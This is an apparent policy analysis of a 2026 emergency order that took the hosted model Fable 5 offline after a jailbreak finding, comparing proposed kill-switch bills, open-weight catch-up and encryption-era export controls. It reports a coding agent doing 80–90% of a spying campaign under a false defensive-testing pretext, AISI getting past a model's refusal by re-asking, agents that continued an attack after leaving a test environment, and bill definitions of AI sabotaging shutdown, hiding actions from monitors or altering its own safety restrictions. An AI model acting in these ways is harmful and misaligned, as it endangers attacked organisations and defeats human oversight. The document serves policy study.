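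The testers also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so these figures suggest what an attacker might gain from a complete jailbreak. If someone had found one for Fable 5, the extra damage could have been large, and taking the model offline could easily have been justified.

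Hackers working for governments use hosted models. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding agent to spy on about thirty organizations (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). The hackers told the model it was doing defensive security testing, and it carried out an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. This pretext was similar to the ordinary code-fixing requests in Amazon's report.

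Officials can also argue that the order got results. Hours of phone calls on June 12 had not led to a pause or a repair, and the new classifier and Anthropic's commitments to the government came after the order. The company also began setting up a team to monitor reports of jailbreaks around the clock and started a program for outside researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5.

The order probably made the repair faster, but it is hard to say by how much. Anthropic already knew about Amazon's finding and says it routinely updates its classifiers as it learns of new techniques. Some of its commitments only continued earlier work. But the order came only three days after the release, so nobody knows how quickly Anthropic would have acted without it. The improvement came from pressure on the company rather than from keeping users away from the model, and officials could have applied that pressure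 in narrower ways.

Shutting off the models probably prevented little harm. Attackers might have wanted Fable 5, but the known jailbreak gave them almost nothing new, and Anthropic wrote on June 30 that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Mythos 5 had rare abilities, but only approved organizations could use it, so the order could stop few attackers. The main exception would be if one of those organizations had let China gain access to it, as officials reportedly feared.

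### How long a lead lasts

Even if a model has unique abilities, others eventually catch up. This matters most when the models that catch up are open-weight, because nobody can withdraw them and their users can remove the safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the July test. When another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, refused a task, AISI got around the refusal by asking again a few times.

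AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the most relevant measurements. AISI tested models on 70 hacking tasks, some suitable for a data analyst with no security training and others for an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a model almost seven months older. AISI had found a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025.

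Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured general ability instead. For each open-weight model, Raschka measured the time between the first day a public closed model scored as well and the day the open model's weights were released. Epoch AI, a research group, also found a short gap on its own general index. But *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found a longer gap on tests whose questions are private. Public test scores may therefore make open-weight models look closer to the leading closed models than they are.

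| Source | What it measured | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4 | 64 days |
| Raschka | General ability of Amazon's Ergo on December 1 | 175 days |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General ability on private tests | 8 to 10 months |

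By Raschka's measure, open-weight models have caught up with Fable 5. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher than Fable 5, on November 4, 148 days after Fable 5's release. On December 1, Amazon, whose researchers had found the jailbreak, published the weights of Ergo, which scores about the same as Fable 5. The June controls lasted about an eighth of the 148 days it took the first open-weight model to catch up.

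A good general score does not prove that a model is good at hacking, and Moonshot tried to separate general ability from hacking ability in K3.1 Pro. It removed hacking material from the model's training and said it did not want to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported results from Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. The released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the hacking material left in and 33.3% for Kimi K3.

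The cuts removed about a tenth of the model's successes, but it was still far better at exploiting flaws than the version from three months before. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, scored 85.7% on the same test, so one company's restraint did not stop people from getting the ability by downloading a rival model. Moonshot says its model remains behind the best closed ones. Moonshot's test differs from the one AISI and CAISI used in July, but the size of the jump suggests that the gap they found has since narrowed considerably.

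These gains did not require training new models from scratch. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more training. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further, then held back its weights for safety testing because it had become so much better at finding and exploiting flaws. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in their code before users receive the update, and GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on the browser for roughly $1,000, according to a report that Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed in October.

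Many attackers do not need the best model. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects AI to make it easier, faster and cheaper to exploit weaknesses, starting with organizations that have neglected basic security. They add that the AI-run campaigns seen so far used familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords. Shutting down one American model does not stop attackers from looking for these with an open-weight model. It may stop some who use ordinary commercial accounts, but a provider can also stop them by closing those accounts.

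Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, pointed out an inconsistency in the department's policy in a post quoted by CyberScoop: the bureau that stopped Fable 5 also lets American companies sell advanced AI chips to China in return for a share of the revenue. Developers use such chips to train and run rival models, so the sales may shorten the lead the order was supposed to protect.

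### What defenders lost

AISI regards the gap between closed and open models as preparation time. Defenders who can use the best closed models have a few months to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. But the June order took Mythos 5 away from defenders who were using it this way. The American organizations on Lutnick's list lost it for 14 days, or 7% to 12% of a four-to-seven-month gap. Foreign partners waited longer.

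Nobody has published a count of the flaws that went unfixed in those weeks. The loss may have been serious, because Anthropic had reported that an earlier version of Mythos found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. But defenders still had other models, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that much of their work, such as sorting through logs and deciding which patches to install first, does not require the best model. The lost time probably mattered most to people searching for unknown flaws in widely used software, since fixing one such flaw can protect millions of users.

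Some defenders had complained that Fable 5's safeguards blocked routine security work, and the new classifier made this worse. Such work is hard for Anthropic's filters to classify because a request to find a flaw looks much the same whether the person wants to fix it or exploit it.

Allies had particular reason to complain. Maldonado reports British lawmakers' claim that hospitals, companies and researchers were using Fable 5 when it went offline. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how an allied country's defenders can lose the best models by obeying the order, while attackers turn to open-weight models or disguise themselves as ordinary customers. When Lutnick began restoring access to Mythos 5, he started with American institutions, although the same attackers threaten British and French hospitals.

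### What the order cost in foreign trust

The order also gave foreign governments a reason to depend less on American AI. Woodward and Rogoyski report the French president's warning that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight, and they compare this dependence to satellite navigation. Until 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, and even afterward it could deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Russia revived its system and China built another, and the three together spent tens of billions of dollars.

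Few countries could do the same with AI. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for the most advanced models, and the cost of training one keeps rising. A government that wants a model nobody else can switch off is more likely to download an open-weight one and run it on its own computers. Maldonado calls the shutdown "a gift to Chinese open-weight developers" because many of the best open-weight models come from China.

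If customers left a model after a shutdown, everyone could also become less safe. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that when governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, people move to unsupervised channels. Gomes cites smuggled chips and a 2025 survey in which 69% of organizations suspected, or had evidence, that employees were using forbidden AI tools. These examples show that people get around restrictions, but neither involves customers leaving a model this way. Anthropic, which detected misuse by the Chinese hackers in 2025, could no longer detect misuse by customers who left.

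The number of customers who will leave is uncertain. An open-weight model may be several months behind, and governments can also restrict access to it. In July Washington reportedly considered limiting the use of Chinese open-weight models, and in October China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting AI tools that find vulnerabilities. Most large buyers will probably keep using American models and pay for a backup, which Maldonado describes as a tax on productivity. That backup will be worth more if Washington orders shutdowns more often.

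### How far the encryption comparison holds

Critics of the order often compare it to the encryption controls of the 1990s. Woodward and Rogoyski write that those controls failed because knowledge of encryption spread through academic papers and free software. Their account is too simple, because the controls probably kept strong encryption out of many everyday products for years. But the controls did little to stop determined people from getting it, and determined attackers are the main worry with Fable 5. Whether the comparison applies depends largely on how a company distributes its model.

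| | Encryption software in the 1990s | Hosted AI model | Open-weight AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Anyone with the program could copy it. | Users receive answers but no copy of the model. | Anyone can copy the weights. |
| Suppliers | Hundreds, in dozens of countries | A few companies, mostly American | A few companies, mostly Chinese |
| Availability abroad | Foreign companies sold similar products. | Rivals take months to match the best model. | People can download it almost anywhere. |
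| Main use | Protecting information | Both attack and defense | Both attack and defense |
| Repair | Each user had to install a new version. | The provider can change it for everyone at once. | The developer cannot change existing copies. |
| Pace of change | A key length could stay useful for years. | A lead lasts for months. | New versions improve within months. |

The most important difference between PGP and Fable 5 is how easily people could copy them. People went on copying PGP around the world while customs officials spent nearly three years investigating Zimmermann. Lutnick's letter took Fable 5 offline in under five hours. Export controls can work on a hosted model like Fable 5, but not on an open-weight one.

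This difference from PGP lasts only while the provider keeps the model's weights secret. Barnett (2026) explains in *The Closing Window* that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialized chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest open models are about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive. If a thief published Fable 5's weights, a government would be in the same position as with PGP, and Barnett doubts that it could stop people from running the model.

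Leading AI models are also easier to control than encryption was in the 1990s, because very few companies can afford to train one and officials can deal with each company directly. The surveys of foreign encryption found hundreds of products, many from small firms that needed little more than a skilled programmer. But a single capable company can undermine control of AI by publishing its model's weights, and by October at least three Chinese companies were releasing open-weight models with strong hacking capabilities.

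The skeptics are partly right about foreign availability. Encryption companies complained that they could not sell abroad what foreigners could already buy in their own countries. Anthropic can make the same complaint about Amazon's technique, since a Chinese model could find the same flaws. Maldonado would therefore make the government show that a capability is not available in foreign or open-weight systems before it restricts an American system. The government could have met that standard in July for the most advanced hacking, because Kimi K3 had failed to take full control of the target for any of the 41 flaws.

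Governments also have a better reason to control a hacking model than they had for encryption. Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it, and officials objected because they could read fewer messages. Someone who uses AI to break into a hospital's computers harms people who had no say. But defenders use the same ability to protect those computers. Controls on either technology can therefore weaken security, as encryption export controls did by leading to the weak encryption that the FREAK attack exploited.

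A temporary shutdown also makes more sense for a hosted model. Anthropic could repair Fable 5 while it was offline and give every user the new safeguards on July 1. In the 1990s, no repair could have removed the government's objection to encryption products, because it objected to the strong encryption they were made to provide.

The pace of change supports the skeptics' view. The government set its 40-bit limit for mass-market encryption in 1992 and did not allow general exports of 56-bit products until 1998. If it had barred American companies in June from offering any hosted model as capable as Fable 5, their foreign customers could have downloaded a more capable one from Moonshot by November.

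## What would a better emergency power look like?

Most critics of the June 12 order accept that the government should be able to stop a dangerous AI model. They disagree about who should decide, how much proof should come first and how long a model should stay offline.

Two of the House members who questioned Lutnick in June have since sponsored bills. In July, Representative Ted Lieu introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9917, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. The same month, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9925, a general bill on leading AI developers with one section on emergency orders. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it on October 16, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill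 after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Atlantic Council, a Washington research group, has published a shorter list of reforms. The European Union's AI Act already includes a power of this kind.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Atlantic Council | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Homeland security secretary | Commerce secretary | Federal court, if Commerce asks | BIS, on a written finding by CAISI | European Commission |
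| Trigger | An incident that has already happened | Imminent catastrophic risk | Foreseeable and imminent catastrophic risk | Broad, ongoing harm | Breach of duties or serious systemic risk |
| Evidence | The secretary's determination | Preliminary determination, then a written finding | A case that persuades a judge | Written finding | Grounds that make the measure necessary |
| Notice | None before the order | Notice and a chance to fix the fault, unless too urgent | The company can normally answer in court | A published notice period | At least 10 working days to respond, unless too urgent |
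| Narrower steps | Order must be proportionate | Order can restrict rather than suspend | Judge considers the harm of blocking | Published line between a bug and an emergency | Talks, repairs or binding commitments |
| Duration | No limit | 45 days, then 90, renewable | Set by the court | 30 days, renewable on new evidence | No fixed limit |
| Review | The same secretary, then the D.C. Circuit | Agency hearing, then federal courts in Washington | Appeal to a higher court | Published appeal process | EU courts |
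| Return to service | No conditions | Conditions stated in each order | Set by the court | Order lapses unless renewed | Commission can accept commitments and close the case |

Neither House bill was close to becoming law in the fall. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The FRONTIER Act was still before the Energy and Commerce Committee that month, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

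### What the June executive order left open

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2 could have settled some of these points ten days before Lutnick's letter, but instead it gave agencies until August 1 to design the voluntary system for vetting models before release. According to the Atlantic Council, the NSA runs the classified tests that determine which models qualify. The NSA also works with the Treasury and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, on how companies share their models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, has only a supporting role.

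Section 3(c) of the order disclaims mandatory licensing. According to Perez, the order's only firm enforcement provision directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The order gives no one the power to halt a model already in use.

The Atlantic Council had recommended that the framework set out public criteria for restricting a model. These would cover which capabilities lead to a review, how serious a flaw must be to count as an emergency, how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal. The White House says it finished the framework on time, but it did not publish it. Some details of the tests may have to stay secret, but companies cannot plan around unpublished criteria. The next president could revoke the order, so the Council wants Congress to put the criteria into a statute.

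### What existing laws leave out

Perez provides the broadest evidence on how laws handle stopping AI systems, judging the forty instruments by what people can technically stop, who may stop it, on what evidence and with whose knowledge. Even the seven with binding requirements do not fully explain how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system may restart. Leading developers' safety frameworks have no provision for halting a model that is already running.

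Using the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, Perez found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of harmful incidents. Perez started with about 1,400 incidents, which two language models from rival laboratories classified separately under rules set in advance. People mostly lacked the legal authority to stop the system in cases such as deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, and the technical means in cases involving vehicles and robots. More autonomous systems were stopped more often.

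Setting the rules in advance made it harder to adjust them to suit a theory. But two language models can make the same mistakes, and deciding whether somebody could have stopped a system requires imagining events that never happened. The database also overrepresents failures, because systems stopped in time rarely make the news. The 80% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often people fail to stop dangerous AI. The survey of laws is more useful for drafting a statute because it identifies a specific omission, the rules for restarting.

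Perez recommends requiring companies to keep the ability to stop an AI agent at several points, and giving officials emergency power over infrastructure such as cloud services. Before OpenAI traced the July attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, officials would not have known which developer to send an order to, but they might have been able to identify the servers.

### Must something already have gone wrong?

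Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the homeland security secretary, acting through the head of CISA, can issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- An AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something that its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage.
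- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or getting access to its own weights.

The Fable 5 jailbreak fits none of these well. Amazon's researchers found it while testing the model, and Lieu's bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws.) The bill is also mainly about AI systems that act against instructions, whereas officials in June worried about people misusing one.

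The definition is very broad in other ways, because three of the four kinds of incident require no minimum level of harm. Read literally, it would cover a coding assistant that hid one failed test from a monitor. The secretary's order must be "proportionate", which should prevent a shutdown in that case, but the secretary is the first to judge what is proportionate.

It is unclear whether the bill would have covered the Hugging Face attack, which began in a test but continued after the agents left the controlled environment. After that attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

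The FRONTIER Act lets officials act before any harm occurs, but only if there is a "present or impending" risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The model must contribute by helping someone make a weapon, including a cyber weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping human control.

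This definition does not settle the main factual dispute of June. Help with a weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available", and Anthropic says that other public models could do everything in Amazon's report. But a separate exclusion covers public information only if people can find it somewhere "other than a foundation model", meaning a general-purpose AI model. The government could argue that Congress therefore did not want a model excused because another model offers the same help. Anthropic could answer that help from a public model is publicly available in the ordinary sense. Congress could easily settle this by saying whether officials must compare a model with its rivals.

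Anthropic's draft has nearly the same thresholds, which come from California law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with critics that the thresholds are too high, and points to the Hugging Face attack. Nobody has reported damage from that attack anywhere near $1 billion.

The Atlantic Council's requirement of "broad, ongoing harm" is stricter still in one respect, because a jailbreak that nobody has used causes no ongoing harm. The Council says its rules would not prevent action against a genuine threat, but this one would if read literally. A better test, from the coal mining law, is whether the harm is likely to occur before the company can fix the problem.

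The bills also cover different companies. Lieu's bill applies to AI systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing power at cloud prices. It covers a company only if the company offers the technology to others through an API or hosted service and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. This leaves out a start-up in its first year of sales, however dangerous its model, although the secretary can revise the definitions by rule. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders can apply to any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, whatever its revenue, and can cover models that a company uses only internally.

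### Should officials or a judge decide?

Anthropic's draft bill would move the decision from officials to a federal judge. The Commerce Department would have to petition the court with a detailed case, and the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the independent evaluators who check the company's models. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*.

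Safety advocates reacted angrily. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model online. Hashim thinks the bill might make a dangerous model harder to block than it is now. The bill is also narrower than what Anthropic proposed in June. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the company's proposed test was a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", which did not have to be imminent.

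Critics also doubted the evidence a court would see. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but not need a license, and the companies they check could pay them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, the same deadline as in the FRONTIER Act, which does require licenses.

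Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replies that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. He wants courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with workplace dangers, and accepts that the standard must not be so high that officials never use the power. Mowshowitz answers that some AI disasters would be irreversible, so officials should take the model down first and argue afterward in a quick court challenge.

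Anthropic's approach gives the best protection against the favoritism that critics suspected in June. A judge can also act within hours, as Harvard's case over its foreign students showed. But government lawyers would first have to turn a technical report into evidence, and the judge could not simply rely on the evaluators' opinion.

When formal powers are slow, a regulator may turn to publicity instead, as the Consumer Product Safety Commission often does. The commission generally has to offer a company a hearing before it can order a recall, although it can go to court over an imminent hazard. In July 2021 it began a case against Amazon over carbon monoxide detectors and other goods that outside sellers had sold on Amazon's site, and it issued the final order in January 2025. In April 2021, after a child's death, it publicly warned parents to stop using a Peloton treadmill. Peloton called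 the warning misleading but agreed to a recall 18 days later.

Officials who had to go to court over every AI model would probably turn to informal pressure too, as they already did with OpenAI in June. A public warning about a jailbreak would also be riskier than one about a treadmill, because it could tell attackers where to look. Private requests leave even less for a court to examine, so an emergency power that is too hard to use may protect companies less than its drafters expect.

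The Atlantic Council would keep the decision inside the government but split it between two bodies. CAISI would assess the model, and BIS could restrict it only if CAISI had issued a written finding. The Council admits that CAISI has too little money and no confirmed director. It also warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if a disclosure can lead to enforcement. Both bodies belong to the Commerce Department, so a secretary who wanted a particular finding could pressure the people writing it.

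The FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary for AI security in the same department. A LessWrong post objects in its title that *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office*. Testing a model over a weekend takes staff and equipment that someone has to fund in advance.

### The export control loophole

A new statute would achieve little if officials could ignore it and send another is-informed letter. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act's emergency section as the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model "on imminent-catastrophic-risk grounds". Lutnick cited a different ground, foreign military intelligence, and a future secretary could do the same and argue that the act does not apply.

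Anthropic's draft has a similar problem. According to Stanciuc, it would bar every other agency and official from suspending a model, but Cimino says it would not replace export controls. If Cimino is right, an official who did not want to go to court could still use export controls to take a model offline, as happened with Fable 5. Congress could prevent this by forbidding officials to use export law to cut Americans off from a hosted model, while letting them bar named foreign customers.

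### Narrower measures before a shutdown

Lieu's bill contains the longest list of alternatives to a shutdown. It would have the homeland security secretary consider requiring companies to be able to slow a model down, disable one capability, or move its users to a backup system or an earlier version. Companies would also have to be able to suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use. Anthropic could have used such tools in June, since it had an older model ready and classifiers that recognized some kinds of request, but they would not have solved its problem with nationality.

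The secretary does not have to try the milder measures first. The FRONTIER Act is stricter because officials must normally give the company notice and a chance to fix the fault before issuing even a provisional order. They can skip this step if they themselves decide that the danger is too close.

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can tell a provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before doing so, the Commission's AI Office can hold talks with the company, and the Commission can make the company's promises binding. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the act's timetable, the Commission could use these powers from August 2, 2026.

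If the 2026 dispute over Fable 5 had arisen under the AI Act, Anthropic could have obeyed an order by blocking access by location, without checking anyone's passport, because the Commission's power covers the European market. Perez faults the Act for not specifying who may order a suspension or when operation may resume. That criticism applies mainly to the rules on stop buttons and on businesses that use high-risk systems, since Article 93 gives that power to the Commission. But Article 93 also sets no deadline for restoring a model.

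A recall can fix a product while people keep using it. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because its driver-assistance system did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. Tesla fixed the cars with a software update sent over the internet, and owners kept driving in the meantime. Anthropic could have updated Fable 5 in the same way if officials had let it stay online for two weeks with wider filters.

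### Expiry, appeals and the way back

The Atlantic Council wants emergency orders to expire after 30 days unless officials renew them with new evidence. It would also require officials to send their written finding to the commerce and intelligence committees in both houses of Congress within 48 hours. Under that rule, Congress would have received the evidence for the June controls by June 14. The 30-day limit would not have shortened those controls, which lasted 18 days, but Anthropic could have negotiated knowing that they would end.

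The FRONTIER Act allows a provisional order of up to 45 days on a preliminary determination, followed by a final order of up to 90 days. Officials could therefore keep a model offline for 135 days before needing a fresh finding, almost as long as the first open-weight model took to catch up with Fable 5. A shorter first order would put more pressure on officials to explain themselves. If the limit had been seven days, Lutnick would have had to justify a renewal on June 19, about a week before he judged Anthropic's safeguards good enough for any release. But officials might renew orders routinely, as presidents have done with national emergencies.

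Lieu's bill sets no expiry date. A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary has five days to answer. If the secretary doesn't answer in time, the request fails. The order stays in force throughout.

Aviation law has the same two deadlines but a much better reviewer. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) suspends an airline's certificate in an emergency, the airline has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review whether there is an emergency. The board has five days to decide, and if it finds no emergency, the suspension stops while the appeal continues. Congress could give the same job for AI models to a small independent board with security clearance.

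The FAA's groundings also show how to set conditions for returning to service. On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The next day, the FAA grounded about 171 aircraft with the same kind of panel until airlines inspected them. It approved the final inspection instructions 18 days later, and airlines could fly each aircraft once it passed. The grounding lasted about as long as the Fable 5 controls, but the FAA published its reason and limited the order to aircraft with the suspect part.

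A regulator can also wait too long. The FAA let an earlier version, the 737 MAX 8, keep flying after a crash in Indonesia in October 2018. A second crash, in Ethiopia, brought the death toll to 346. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, on March 13, 2019, after many other countries had done so. The aircraft stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months, until the FAA published a list of required changes to its software, wiring and pilot training.

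AI officials lack some of the FAA's advantages. The FAA had approved the aircraft's design and could compare physical parts with a known standard. Aircraft engineers also do not have to worry that someone is looking for a way around each repair. If the condition for lifting a shutdown order were "no jailbreak can work," the model would stay offline forever. Requiring that testers fail to reproduce one known technique would be much easier to meet and check, but a slightly different technique might still work.

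Both House bills allow appeals to court. Under Lieu's bill, a company has 60 days to appeal to the D.C. Circuit. The bill lacks the exemption that makes export orders hard to challenge, so judges could probably ask whether the secretary had evidence and a sensible reason. The FRONTIER Act gives the developer an expedited hearing within the department, where the secretary has to justify the order. The developer can then seek review in the federal courts in Washington.

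Neither bill gives customers such as Legion LegalTech their own right to this review. Lieu's bill does require the company, as far as practicable, to tell users about an order and how it might affect them. The company must also preserve the model's weights and operating records, which would help a court later establish what happened.

Penalties give companies a reason to obey first and appeal later. Lieu's bill sets a maximum fine of $20 million a day for violating its emergency section, including a shutdown order, and $2 million a day for other violations. The secretary must give notice and a chance for a hearing before imposing either fine. At the higher rate, the smallest company covered would owe its previous year's AI revenue in as little as 25 days, while a very large company could keep paying for months. The FRONTIER Act's maximum for violating an emergency order is $10 million per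 violation per day, and a willful violation can also bring up to 10 years in prison, according to PolicyRisk.

### A jailbreak on a Friday afternoon

Suppose a security company shows officials a jailbreak for a popular hosted model at 4 p.m. on a Friday. The jailbreak makes the model write working attacks on software that hundreds of hospitals use. Nobody seems to have used the jailbreak yet. The developer can block all such requests that night, but this would also block much ordinary programming help. A more precise repair would take ten days.

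Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the homeland security secretary could probably do nothing on Friday, because the security company found the jailbreak in a test. If criminals used it on Saturday and caused $60 million of damage, the attack would still not meet the bill's threshold unless people died or officials could call it a loss of control. Once the damage reached $100 million, the secretary could shut the model down immediately. The law would then be too loose, because the order would have no end date. If the order came on Saturday night, the company could petition by Monday night but might wait until the following Saturday for an answer from the same secretary.

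Under Anthropic's draft, government lawyers would spend Friday evening writing a petition, which would need to show that an attack was imminent and could seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. If a judge was available and found the evidence clear, he or she might issue an order on Saturday. But a judge who wanted to hear both sides' experts could easily take until the middle of the next week, and the model would stay online until then unless the developer voluntarily took it down. That is too slow for a jailbreak that somebody could post online at any moment. If export law remained available, officials might send a letter on Friday night instead.

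The FRONTIER Act handles the first evening best. Commerce officials could give the developer a few hours to block the dangerous requests, and they would not need an order if it did. If it refused, they could restrict the model that night. But they could also declare the danger too urgent to give notice and suspend the whole model for 45 days, more than four times as long as the repair would take. The company could ask for a hearing, but the model might well be offline for much of the wait. The act is also too slow for smaller dangers, because officials would have no emergency power under it if the likely damage were $300 million and few injuries.

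Congress could fix most of this by changing a few provisions of the FRONTIER Act. It could limit the first order to seven days, lower the damage threshold for measures that leave the model online, and let an independent board decide within five days whether the emergency was real. Under these rules, officials on that Friday would order the developer to block the dangerous requests and give it a written summary of the evidence. Translators and lawyers could still use the model on Saturday morning. By the next Friday, officials would have to justify to the board keeping the wider filter on for the three days until the repair was ready.
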